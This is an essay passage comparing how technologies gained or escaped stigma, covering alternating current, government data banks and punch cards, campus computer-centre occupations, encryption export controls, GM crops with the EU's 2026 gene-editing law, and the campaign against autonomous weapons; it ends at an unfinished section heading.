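Pressure on alternating current continued after Brown was exposed. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a busy Manhattan street while a crowd watched. Brown wrote to Edison on 7 November that the city's Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts, lower than he had asked for. He counted 40 deaths from high-voltage alternating current. Brown had reason to exaggerate, but people had seen Feeks die and were afraid regardless of what Brown said.

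The campaign also depended on persuading people that nobody could make the current safe. In a circular of December 1888, Brown conceded that companies could make arc lighting safe, though it also used dangerous voltages, but said they could not do the same for high-voltage alternating current. The most popular remedy was to bury the wires, but Edison argued in an article reproduced by Tesla Universe that this would increase the danger by bringing them closer to the ground. New York cut down the overhead wires in Manhattan and moved the lines underground anyway. Engineers also improved the insulation, and in 1897 insurers and engineers agreed on a national electrical code. These measures reduced the danger without lowering the voltage.

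Electricity companies had strong reasons to prefer alternating current, the cheaper system. Edison went to Virginia in 1890 to support a bill limiting the voltage, but it failed. In 1892 his company, the campaign's main sponsor, merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, which sold the system he had condemned. In 1896 alternating current from Niagara Falls began to power Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

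In 1888 alternating current was still of little value to the public. It had been on sale for two years, few homes had electricity of any kind, and gas lamps or direct current could replace it. Its main protection was the savings investors expected from it. A lamp looked the same whichever current lit it, so it was hard to think of alternating current in the home as a separate category. There is plenty of evidence that people feared the wires, but little that anyone thought less of a neighbour for having electric light.

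### The National Data Center

Opposition to computers began with concern about how governments might use them. In 1965 a committee of social scientists recommended that the US government gather its statistics in one national data centre. Twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers could hardly find out what data existed. Kraus (2013) reports in *Statistical Dèjá Vu* that the proponents considered the plan a dull administrative improvement. One of them, Edgar Dunn, wrote after the first hearings that he hadn't "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy.

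Cornelius Gallagher, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, led hearings on the plan in July 1966. He accepted that nobody intended to compile files on individuals, but worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The sociologist Vance Packard told the hearings that Big Brother might turn out to be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency. According to *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a blog about the history of computer security, the computer engineer Paul Baran warned that everyone working with shared computer systems had a responsibility to act if his industry wanted to avoid outside regulation.

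Newspapers across the country attacked the plan, as did a nun, a rabbi and the Daughters of the American Revolution. One headline called the data centre "A Giant Peeping Tom", which comes closer to stigma than most of the criticism because a Peeping Tom is disgraceful, not just dangerous. The disgrace attached to the government as a snoop. Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014) describes *The Atlantic*'s November 1967 cover on the subject, which showed an evil Uncle Sam producing data in a dark control room.

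In 1967 officials promised that the centre would hold only summaries and samples, and by 1970 they had stopped working on it. The plan was easy to give up because the agencies kept their data and the Census Bureau was already doing some of the work. Kraus concludes that researchers should explain their plans better, but a clearer explanation could not have answered Gallagher, who feared what later governments might do with the centre, not what Dunn intended.

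The government kept collecting personal data after the data centre was stopped. A Senate study later found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. *Look* magazine had pointed out in 1968 that agencies able to match one another's records already had a data centre in practice.

Kraus links the dispute to the Privacy Act of 1974, though Congress passed the act just after Watergate, which had given it new reasons to distrust official files. The act requires federal agencies to disclose what record systems they keep, lets people see and correct their own records, and restricts agencies from sharing those records without consent. It has many exceptions and does not cover private companies. In 2025 unions relied on it when they sued to keep a White House cost-cutting team out of Social Security records, but the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case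 continued.

### The punch card as a symbol

Few Americans in the 1960s had seen a computer, but nearly all had handled a punch card, a stiff paper card that stored information as a pattern of holes. *Do Not Fold, Spindle or Mutilate*, Lubar's history of the card, explains that companies sent the cards out as bills and printed warnings on them because a creased card would jam the machine. Many people took the warning as a sign that they had to adapt to the machine.

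Students at the University of California, Berkeley, targeted the punch cards used for class registration during the Free Speech Movement, a protest that began in late 1964 over a ban on raising money for political causes on campus. They burned the cards, punched them to spell "STRIKE", and fed in false ones to enrol people who didn't exist. One student wore a sign asking people not to "bend, fold, spindle or mutilate" him. The students were protesting against an impersonal university, and the cards gave them a visible object to attack.

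Using the machines carried a little shame, at least within the movement. Its leaders admitted, with some embarrassment, that they were borrowing the university's own IBM machine to keep track of people.

Lubar's later examples suggest that the hostility did not keep punch cards out of ordinary life. People made them into Christmas decorations, a greeting-card company sold a birthday card shaped like one, and dating services advertised with pictures of them. About 600 million federal cheques were still punch cards in 1985. Businesses gave up punch cards because newer ways of storing data worked better.

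In Germany, the Nazis used punch cards in censuses that recorded religion and national origin. Lubar links this history to a backlash against census-taking in Germany and the Netherlands in the 1960s and 1970s. Opponents objected to state power, drawing on the memory of what the Nazi state had done. In 1983 West Germany's constitutional court struck down parts of a census law and recognized a right to decide how others use one's personal data.

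### Attacks on campus computer centres

Between 1968 and 1971, protesters attacked or occupied computer centres on North American campuses at least 27 times, and in ten of these cases they tried to destroy equipment. Commentators at the time compared the students to the Luddites, English workers who broke textile machinery in the 1810s. In his history of the attacks, *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968*, Larson (2023) argues that the students acted far more out of opposition to racism and war than out of hatred of computers.

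The strongest evidence comes from the first destruction of a computer centre, at Sir George Williams University in Montreal. Black students had accused a biology professor of marking them down because of their race, and by January 1969 they were planning to occupy the administrative offices. Then a student newspaper printed the minutes of a private meeting at which administrators worried about protecting the computer centre. The students occupied the centre instead. For almost two weeks they checked the temperature and humidity of the machine room to keep the computer safe. Students took an axe to the machines only when riot police stormed the building, and a fire broke out.

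Students at New York University seized a computer worth at least $2 million in May 1970 and demanded $100,000 in bail for jailed members of the Black Panther Party. In a flyer, they called the machine a "tool of oppression", but said they were holding it because the university would respond only to a real threat. After they left, two mathematicians found a burning fuse leading to jugs of homemade napalm and put it out. Protesters at Brandeis called the computer they held a "$200,000 lever". In these cases, protesters targeted the computer because it was useful.

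Protesters against military research, by contrast, wanted the work itself to stop. In August 1970 four men bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin that housed the Army Math Research Center. *The Blast That Changed Everything*, in *On Wisconsin*, records that they killed Robert Fassnacht, a physics researcher with three young children, and damaged 26 buildings. Their target was the university's work for the army. Opposition to military work had also driven the earlier campus protests against Dow Chemical for making napalm.

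Larson may understate the dislike of computers. He admits that nobody can know how each protester felt, and some people did oppose the machines themselves. Harvey Matusow founded an International Society for the Abolition of Data Processing Machines and published a manual of sabotage in 1968. One of his suggestions was to befriend data processing workers and then shame and demoralize them. This was an explicit attempt to stigmatize computer workers, but few people imitated it. A 1966 national survey, which Larson cites, found mostly optimistic attitudes to computers, with some unease among the people who knew least about them.

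The occupations sometimes worked. The University of Pittsburgh and the University of California, Santa Barbara, created Black studies programmes after students took over their computers. Universities also gave up some military contracts. Hardly any of the protesters had asked universities to give up computers, and the universities kept them.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 20th century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies. In the early 1990s American law still listed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break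 a 40-bit key in eight days.

The National Security Agency and the FBI defended the export controls, and officials warned that strong encryption would help terrorists and drug traffickers. Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed the controls. In 1993 customs officials began investigating Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet. The government dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had published the program's code as a printed book, which the rules allowed them to export. Other opponents wore T-shirts printed with encryption code and a notice that the shirt was a munition.

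The T-shirts show that the label carried little disgrace. The government had put encryption in the same legal category as weapons, but people who used it were proud to break or mock the rule. Unlike poison gas, which was shameful before any treaty banned it, encryption had no bad reputation for the law to reinforce.

Encryption's civilian value was also growing quickly. When Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, few people outside government and banking needed encryption. By the late 1990s online shops depended on it, and American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code was a form of speech. Later that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining limits, though some export rules still apply. In 2015 researchers found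 that many websites still accepted the weak keys the old rules had required for exports, which let attackers break into connections that should have been secure.

### Why the hostility faded

No single explanation fits all of these disputes. Usefulness explains the end of the encryption controls fairly well, and it helps explain the spread of alternating current. It does not explain why people stopped attacking campus computers, which were valuable from the start. That hostility faded as universities made concessions and the Vietnam War ended, because the protesters' main grievances were not about the computers themselves.

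Regulation probably mattered most where the harm was real and people could reduce it. Better wiring made electrocution at home less likely. The Privacy Act addressed some fears about government files, but it covered only federal agencies, and people continued to worry about other record-keepers.

Ownership of computers also changed. In the 1960s they belonged to governments, universities and large companies, which made them easy to see as instruments of control. By the 1980s people could buy their own. In 1984 Apple advertised its new Macintosh with a film in which a woman throws a hammer at a screen showing Big Brother, the figure opponents of the data centre had used to warn people about computers.

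Two of the failed restrictions, the 300-volt limit and the 40-bit limit, capped the property that made the technology useful, regardless of what people used it for. Electrical codes and the Privacy Act governed how people installed wires and what agencies did with records. Those rules lasted, which supports the advice to restrict uses. The data centre is an exception, because its opponents stopped a general capability before anyone had misused it. They could do so partly because only one government was proposing to build it, and that government could do without it.

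## Stigma against genetically modified crops

Genetic modification changes an organism's DNA directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Farmers in the Americas have planted genetically modified (GM) soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale since 1996, while most of Europe has refused to grow them. European opponents objected to the method itself, regardless of the crop or the purpose of the change. Genetic modification is also used in medicine and industry, which makes it an enabling technology. The European reaction is the strongest counterexample to the claim that such technologies never acquire a stigma.

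### Technological stigma

*Technological Stigma* (1995), by Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Paul Slovic, extended the idea of stigma from people to technologies, products and places. By their definition, people shun a stigmatized thing both because it seems dangerous and because it spoils something that was or ought to be good. Food is an obvious candidate for stigma because people expect it to be wholesome. The stigma often begins with an accident or an alarming report that people take as a sign of abnormal risk.

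This sense of "stigma" is broader than the one that applies to weapons, because it doesn't require anyone to be disgraced. Land that people suspect is contaminated can stay unsold even when cleaning it would cost less than a buyer would gain, though nobody thinks badly of the owner. Kunreuther and Slovic accept that this kind of stigma sometimes benefits society, but they also regard it as a powerful force that can do harm.

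The stigma of nuclear weapons spread to the civilian nuclear power industry. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, examined the opposition that was blocking the US government's plans for storing radioactive waste. They traced it to images of dread as old as the discovery of radioactivity, which nuclear weapons made real, and to distrust of the government for mishandling waste from its weapons factories. Poison gas did no comparable damage to the chemical industry, perhaps because a reactor shares a name, a fuel and an invisible hazard with the bomb. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 gave people separate reasons for fear, so the bomb can't explain all of the hostility. The industry survived the stigma and still runs more than 400 reactors.

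### How European shops came to refuse GM food

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). That autumn the first American cargoes of GM soybeans reached European ports. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so food companies could not easily avoid them. Officials were again asking the public to trust their assurances about food safety.

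The timing suggests that BSE made Europeans more suspicious, but it was not the only cause. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. Austria did not find its first case of BSE until 2001, though Austrians had heard about the outbreak in British cattle.

From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes and labelled as such. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well, so shoppers do not seem to have found GM food repellent from the start. Then in August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society later judged his work flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against what they called "Frankenstein foods". Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) describes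 how critics warned of allergies, resistance to antibiotics and genes escaping into other plants. Critics also said that the seeds would give corporations more control over farmers.

The supermarket chain Iceland had already removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and most of its large British rivals followed in 1999. The tomato purée disappeared as well. Even the caterer that ran a staff canteen for Monsanto, the American company that dominated GM seeds, said it was taking GM soya and maize off the menu. No law required these changes. The shops could buy ordinary ingredients at a modest extra cost, and none wanted to be the last chain selling GM food when its rivals were advertising that they had stopped. After the shops removed it, nobody could tell from sales figures how many customers would have refused GM food if it had stayed on sale.

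Governments acted similarly. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM products from October 1998 until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. People call this period the *de facto* moratorium because no law had suspended approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. During the moratorium, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules.

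### Labels and national opt-outs

The EU labelling rules that took effect in 2004 are based on how food is produced. Refined oil from GM soybeans needs a label even if it contains no modified DNA and no laboratory could tell it from other soybean oil. Calls for labels on AI-made work rest on the same principle. But the EU exempted meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Labelling those would have covered much of what Europeans eat every day.

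Governments also gained more freedom to refuse the crops. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) mentions that eight European countries had barred particular GM crops under a "safeguard clause". To use the clause, a government had to claim new evidence of a risk. Since 2015 governments have been able to forbid cultivation without arguing that the crops are harmful, for reasons such as farm policy or land use, and seventeen countries and four regions did so that year.

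Europe's refusal of GM crops came only partly from disgust or distrust. Czech farmers could legally grow an insect-resistant GM maize and began planting it in 2005, but the area gradually fell to zero. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes the decline to paperwork. Opponents who are suing over the EU's newest law say that, in Europe as a whole, consumers and the market did not want the crops, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a report on a campaign website. The two explanations are hard to separate, because public hostility was one reason for the paperwork.

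### Opposition whatever the benefits

If GM food carries a stigma, arguments about its benefits should have little effect on the people who reject it. In the summer of 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin recruited 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. The survey asked about genetically engineering plants and animals. The researchers called people absolute opponents if they disagreed with the statement "I do not oppose this" and agreed that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

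Scott and colleagues set aside 56 people who had contradicted themselves and found that 64 per cent of the rest opposed genetic engineering. Absolute opponents made up 71 per cent of those opposed and 46 per cent of everyone classified. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reported higher proportions from representative samples totalling 1,599 people across three countries. Their 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, gives what appear to be the same results, expressed as shares of all respondents.

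| Survey | Opposed | Opposed whatever the benefits | Absolute opponents as a share of all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| United States, later survey | 65% | 53% | 81% |
| Germany | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| France | 91% | 85% | 93% |

The 2013 survey also asked people to imagine someone eating GM food, such as a woman named Mary who eats tomatoes that scientists have altered to stay fresh longer. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolute opponents rated their disgust at 5.5 on average, other opponents at 4.4 and supporters at 2.6. People who felt more disgust also wanted stricter laws, even after the researchers controlled for how risky people thought the food was.

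Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and rejected this interpretation. They point out that people might also say child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits, but this wouldn't mean those people ignore harm, only that they cannot imagine the practice without it. Similarly, the absolute opponents of GM food believed it was dangerous, so a question about great benefits and minor risks required them to imagine something they thought impossible. Gray and Schein calculated that perceived risk explained 24 per cent of the variation in people's support for restrictions on GM food, while disgust explained 1 per cent.

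The original researchers replied that an absolute value is one that people refuse to trade off against other things, and that someone can hold such a value and also believe that the crops are harmful. They added that Gray and Schein's method had attributed to risk nearly everything that risk and disgust explained jointly. They estimated 30 per cent for risk and 8 per cent for disgust, so perceived risk matters more even on their figures. Disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents better than perceived risk did, but another group of psychologists doubted that the feeling was disgust and attributed it to unease about uncertain threats.

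The survey answers probably overstate how firm people's opposition is. Respondents gave up nothing by saying "no matter what", and 72 per cent were just as absolute about fishing that kills dolphins. The statements covered animals as well as plants, so someone who objected only to engineering animals could count as an absolute opponent. Many of these opponents must also eat GM food regularly, though often without knowing, because GM maize and soya are in a large share of packaged food in the United States. On the other hand, in a separate pilot study, 29 per cent of people who were shown ten arguments for GM food before the questions were still absolute opponents, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not yet seen the arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

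Strong opposition to GM food can affect politics even if it is less absolute than it sounds. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), a representative study in Germany, found that opponents were more willing to donate money to keep GM food out than supporters were to get it in. A politician who allowed the crops could expect anger from opponents and little gratitude from supporters.

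### Where people accepted genetic modification

Europeans accepted the same technique in medicine and cheesemaking, which weakens the counterexample. Since the 1980s, people with diabetes have injected human insulin made by microbes that carry human genes. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) cites this insulin as a well-known product of transgenesis, the transfer of genes between species. It caused far less controversy than modified soybeans did. Cheesemakers in several European countries use a milk-clotting enzyme from modified microbes in place of the traditional one from calves' stomachs, and they don't have to mention it on the label.

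Europe also kept importing GM animal feed. The EU buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soya a year, mostly from countries where nearly all the crop is GM, and European livestock eat most of it. So anyone who buys ordinary European pork or chicken is probably supporting crops that European governments won't let their own farmers grow.

In the Americas the stigma hardly slowed farmers. By the mid-2020s GM crops covered a little over 200 million hectares worldwide, about an eighth of all cropland, and the United States, Brazil and Argentina had about four-fifths of that area. More than nine-tenths of American soybeans, maize and cotton are GM. In southern Brazil farmers planted smuggled GM soybeans before the government legalized them. The EU grows only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, on well under 100,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain.

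This pattern suggests that whether people refused GM crops depended on how much they would lose by doing so. The first GM crops tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects, which helped farmers but gave shoppers nothing they could taste or see. Ordinary maize and soya were available for human food at little extra cost, but livestock farmers could not replace 30 million tonnes of imported feed so cheaply. A European country that refused GM maize might lose some of its harvest, but it gave up no military advantage to a neighbour that planted it, so its government could refuse without waiting for an international agreement.

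But the harm of going without a GM product doesn't fully explain whether people accept it. Patients already had insulin from pigs and cattle when the GM version arrived, so they could have refused it with little harm, but most accepted it. In 2002, Zambia's government rejected GM maize sent as food aid although nearly three million Zambians were short of food. The president, Levy Mwanawasa, called the maize poison. His government also feared that GM maize would spread into local fields and end Zambia's exports to Europe, so stigma in Europe may have given Zambia more to lose by accepting the aid.

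### The technique, the food or the firms

Some of the hostility was toward companies, above all Monsanto. *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, in The New Atlantis, explains that Monsanto's best-selling seeds produced crops that survived glyphosate, a weedkiller the company also sold. A farmer who bought the seed therefore had a reason to buy the weedkiller. The German company Bayer dropped the Monsanto name when it bought the company in 2018.

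Dislike of large companies can't be the main explanation, though, because opponents also fought golden rice, which public researchers developed. Scott and colleagues make the same point. The rice was meant to supply a precursor of vitamin A to poor people, whose children can go blind without the vitamin. In 2024 a Philippine court withdrew permission to grow it after farmers had begun planting.

People also did not object to every unnatural way of changing a plant's genes. For decades breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations and kept the plants they liked. Some varieties of durum wheat, barley and grapefruit come from this method, but shops sell them without a label and few shoppers have heard of it. The leader of a Czech farmers' union complained to iDNES.cz that Europe allowed these imprecise methods and blocked precise ones. Mutation breeding has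 no notorious name, and no campaign ever made it widely known. Genetic modification, like nuclear weapons, could become disreputable only after people put it in a separate category.

Together, the cases of insulin and mutation breeding suggest that the stigma attached to a recognized technique when used on food. That target is narrower than genetic engineering as a whole but far broader than that of a use-based restriction, which would forbid particular crops or traits. A tomato that stayed fresh and a rice designed to prevent blindness met the same suspicion as soybeans that farmers could spray with weedkiller.

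People who ate GM food seem not to have been stigmatized. In the 2013 survey, half of the stories about people like Mary said that the eater knew the food was genetically modified, and the other half said she didn't. If eaters were stigmatized, respondents should have been more disgusted by those who knew. In three of the four stories, they were more disgusted when the eater didn't know, and the researchers suspect they were thinking of a company that had deceived her. Any stigma on people fell on those who made and sold the food. That was enough to change what people ate, because a few supermarket chains decide what most Europeans can buy.

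### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Since about 2012, breeders have been able to edit a plant's own genes with the tool CRISPR, often without leaving foreign DNA behind. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fell under the existing GM law, so restrictions written for the older technique also applied to the new one. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* (2026). The Parliament approved the law on 17 June 2026. The Commission states that the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules still cover edited plants until then.

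The law divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs) into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the main differences between them.

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few and limited, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex |
| Approval | Officials check that the plant qualifies, then treat it much like a conventional one | Risk assessment and authorization under GM law |
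| Labels | On seed and other planting material only | On the product, with full tracing |
| National bans on growing it | No special right to opt out | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that the law will judge the finished plant and no longer the process that produced it, but this is only partly true. Organic farmers may not use an edited plant even if a conventional breeder could have produced the same one, so in that sector the objection is still to the technique. The law also targets the purpose of some edits. It excludes any plant that tolerates weedkiller or produces a known insecticide from NGT-1, however small the edit, and these traits made Monsanto's crops notorious.

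Supporters of gene editing argued that edited plants belonged in a different category from GM food, so they did not have to restore GM food's reputation to get the law passed. Detlef Weigel, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biology, told Deutsche Welle, in the article that Último Segundo republished, that there was no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant without foreign DNA as a classic GM plant. Politicians also had new reasons to want the plants, such as drought and competition from abroad. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that 30 European farm and food organizations welcomed the law. Greece, which had helped to lead the moratorium, changed sides, and members of the European Parliament from its governing party voted for the law, as Dnews complains in *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον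 δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα* (2026).

The older GM crops have not benefited. GMWatch's *Review 606*, published in October 2026, notes that the industry has been unable to roll back the restrictions on them. The stigma against those crops has lasted about thirty years, including more than twenty since the moratorium ended. Edited plants will have spent ten years under the same rules by the time the new law applies.

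The law is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind. Food from NGT-1 plants will carry no label, so shoppers who would still refuse it won't be able to recognize it, and their purchases will not show that they approve. Opponents have focused on this point. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from the association behind Austria's GM-free label, says that producers who want to avoid the technique will face large obstacles. The association's members sell food as GM-free, so they also have a commercial interest in keeping the distinction visible.

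Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the law. German farming groups and organic breeders have separately sued to annul it because it drops testing and labelling for some plants, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Gentechnikverordnung der EU* (2026). GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that both cases appeared on the EU's judicial website in September 2026.

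## The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned against such weapons since 2013, in the main attempt so far to stigmatize a military use of AI. About 100 governments now want binding rules. In November 2026 they failed to start negotiations on a treaty because the United States, Russia and Israel objected and the talks run by consensus. Earlier campaigns opposed a kind of weapon, such as the landmine, but this one opposes a function that many weapons can have.

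### What counts as autonomous

Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The weapon does not have to use AI. Rosert and Sauer (2020) point out in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that close-range defences against incoming missiles have engaged targets without AI for decades. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for hours until it detects a radar, then crash into it.

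Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, sort weapons by how much of an attack they carry out by themselves, from detecting a target to striking it, and by whether they follow a fixed script or adapt through machine learning. A landmine strikes without anyone's approval but follows a very crude script. The software in an F-35 fighter performs the far more complex task of combining data from many sensors, but it leaves the attack to the pilot. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for systems that choose and attack human targets without a fixed script.

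It is hard to know whether any army has used such a system. A UN panel described the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone used in Libya in 2020, as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer denies this and says a person stays in control. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov released a video of a gun module that supposedly finds targets and fires by itself. Solovyeva and Hynek warn that manufacturers may play down what their weapons can do to avoid criticism, or exaggerate it to win customers. The Turkish manufacturer's denial suggests that some stigma attaches to these weapons, as Syria's denials did for gas, but Kalashnikov's video suggests that autonomy is also a selling point.

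### How the campaign began

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics formed in 2009, was the first to organize against autonomous weapons. Few governments paid attention until Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organizations in 66 countries. It asked for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, arguing that a machine should not decide who lives or dies.

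Some supporters tried to influence the people who might build the weapons. From 2018, 247 organizations and 3,253 individuals, many of them in AI and robotics, pledged not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. An engineer who signed and later built one would be breaking a public promise, and could lose standing among colleagues even without a treaty. The pledge doesn't bind people who never signed.

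### The comparison with landmines and blinding lasers

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with two successful ones, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, to find out why the same strategy was now making slow progress. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, whose backing usually determines whether governments take concerns about a weapon seriously, supported new rules or a ban in all three cases, but the cases differed in most other ways.

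| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which is vivid but sounds like science fiction |
| Target | A type of weapon | A type of weapon | A function that makers can add to almost any weapon |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None of its own |
| Evidence of harm | Medical research and memories of soldiers blinded by gas | Hospital data and photographs of survivors | No pictures of victims and no data showing a crisis |
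| Legal principle | Weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering | Attacks must distinguish soldiers from civilians | Humans must keep control, which is not yet a binding rule |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Where states agreed | The CCW, by consensus | Separate talks that allowed a two-thirds vote | No agreement, with talks in the CCW |

When the landmine campaign began, armies regarded mines as ordinary, defensive and indispensable, and the public saw nothing especially shameful in them. Campaigners changed this by collecting hospital records, publishing photographs of people who had lost legs, and comparing mines to weapons of mass destruction. They also published studies arguing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. So a weapon can become disreputable after armies have come to rely on it.

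Campaigners against autonomous weapons can't easily copy this approach. A person shot by an autonomous gun has the same wound as a person shot by a soldier. An autonomous drone may look the same as one a pilot steers remotely, and it may be autonomous for only part of a mission. Autonomous weapons therefore lack at least two of the features that left earlier weapons open to stigma: a vivid harm and a clear line separating them from other weapons.

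Autonomous weapons also have considerable military value. They need fewer operators and can react faster than a person can give orders. A drone that needs no radio link can also keep attacking despite jamming, which both sides use heavily in Ukraine. An army that gives up blinding lasers can dazzle the enemy instead, but it is harder to find a substitute for a drone that works without a radio link.

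### Requiring human control

Rosert and Sauer recommend three changes. The first is to put more weight on human dignity in the moral argument. They argue that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, an objection that would still hold if the technology improved. Campaigners had mostly said that machines would fail to tell civilians from soldiers. Machines may get better at this, and if one ever made fewer mistakes than a human soldier, the argument would favour using it.

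They would also replace the proposed ban with a treaty duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the choice and attack of targets. A ban would have to define autonomous weapons, and almost any weapon may qualify once someone adds the right software, whereas the duty would apply to every weapon. Finally, they would keep the talks in the CCW, because they thought too few influential governments supported a ban in 2020 for separate talks to succeed. They would press CCW members to vote by majority, since the convention does not require consensus.

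The duty solves the problem of definition but may be harder to enforce through shame. Human control comes in degrees, and outsiders can't observe it as they can a gas attack. It is debatable, for example, whether an officer controls an attack if he has two seconds to approve each target on a list that software drew up. A government accused of violating the duty could always answer that a person had approved the attack.

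Rosert and Sauer concede that their method cannot show which factors matter most or which combination would be enough for success. With two successes and one unfinished case, many differences could explain the result. Sauer belongs to the academic committee that helped found the campaign, so the criticism comes from someone who shares its aim.

Stop Killer Robots had begun to change before their paper appeared. In 2019 it published a plan for a treaty that included a duty of human control. It now wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. It has also widened its concerns to cover AI in the use of force more generally, including systems that recommend targets to a human officer, which are even harder to put in a separate category.

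### Whether the stigma backfired

Solovyeva and Hynek argue that the campaign's attempt to create a strong stigma worked against the treaty it wanted. They call this "over-securitization", meaning the presentation of a danger as more urgent than the expert debate about it justifies.

The campaign's message lost focus as more groups joined, because each described the danger differently. Researchers warned of assassinations and ethnic killing, health workers of weapons of mass destruction, Iraq of an arms race, and Ireland of use by the police. Campaigners and journalists also linked autonomous weapons to things people already feared, including landmines, weapons of mass destruction and the robot from the *Terminator* films. These comparisons attracted attention, but they encouraged people to picture a machine that nobody was building.

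Governments could exploit the difference between the popular picture of autonomous weapons and the real ones. In 2018 Russia proposed defining fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without any participation of an operator". Hardly any real system fits this description, since someone usually decides where to send the weapon and when to switch it on. A ban using this definition would leave nearly all of them legal. Solovyeva and Hynek ask whether experts should instead lead a less ambitious debate about rules that every government could accept.

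The difficulty with their explanation is that the landmine campaign did the same things and won a treaty. It brought together more than a thousand organizations and compared mines to weapons of mass destruction. Solovyeva and Hynek answer that autonomous weapons are more complex and that science fiction distorts the debate about them. They may be right, but then complexity could explain most of the failure without any backfire. Russia would have had good reason to want a narrow definition even if nobody had mentioned the *Terminator*.

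A survey described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva casts some doubt on whether the name matters. The researcher asked 500 Americans about "killer robots" and another 500 about "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them. The survey can't show how the name affected diplomats, who could dismiss the subject as science fiction.

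Public opposition also does not prove that a stigma exists, because nobody asked the respondents what they thought of the engineers who design the weapons or the governments that buy them. Defenders of autonomous weapons still argue openly that precise machines could spare civilians. In this respect, the weapons are more like gas in 1915, when Germany defended it as humane, than gas today.

### Whether a treaty would shame states that stay out

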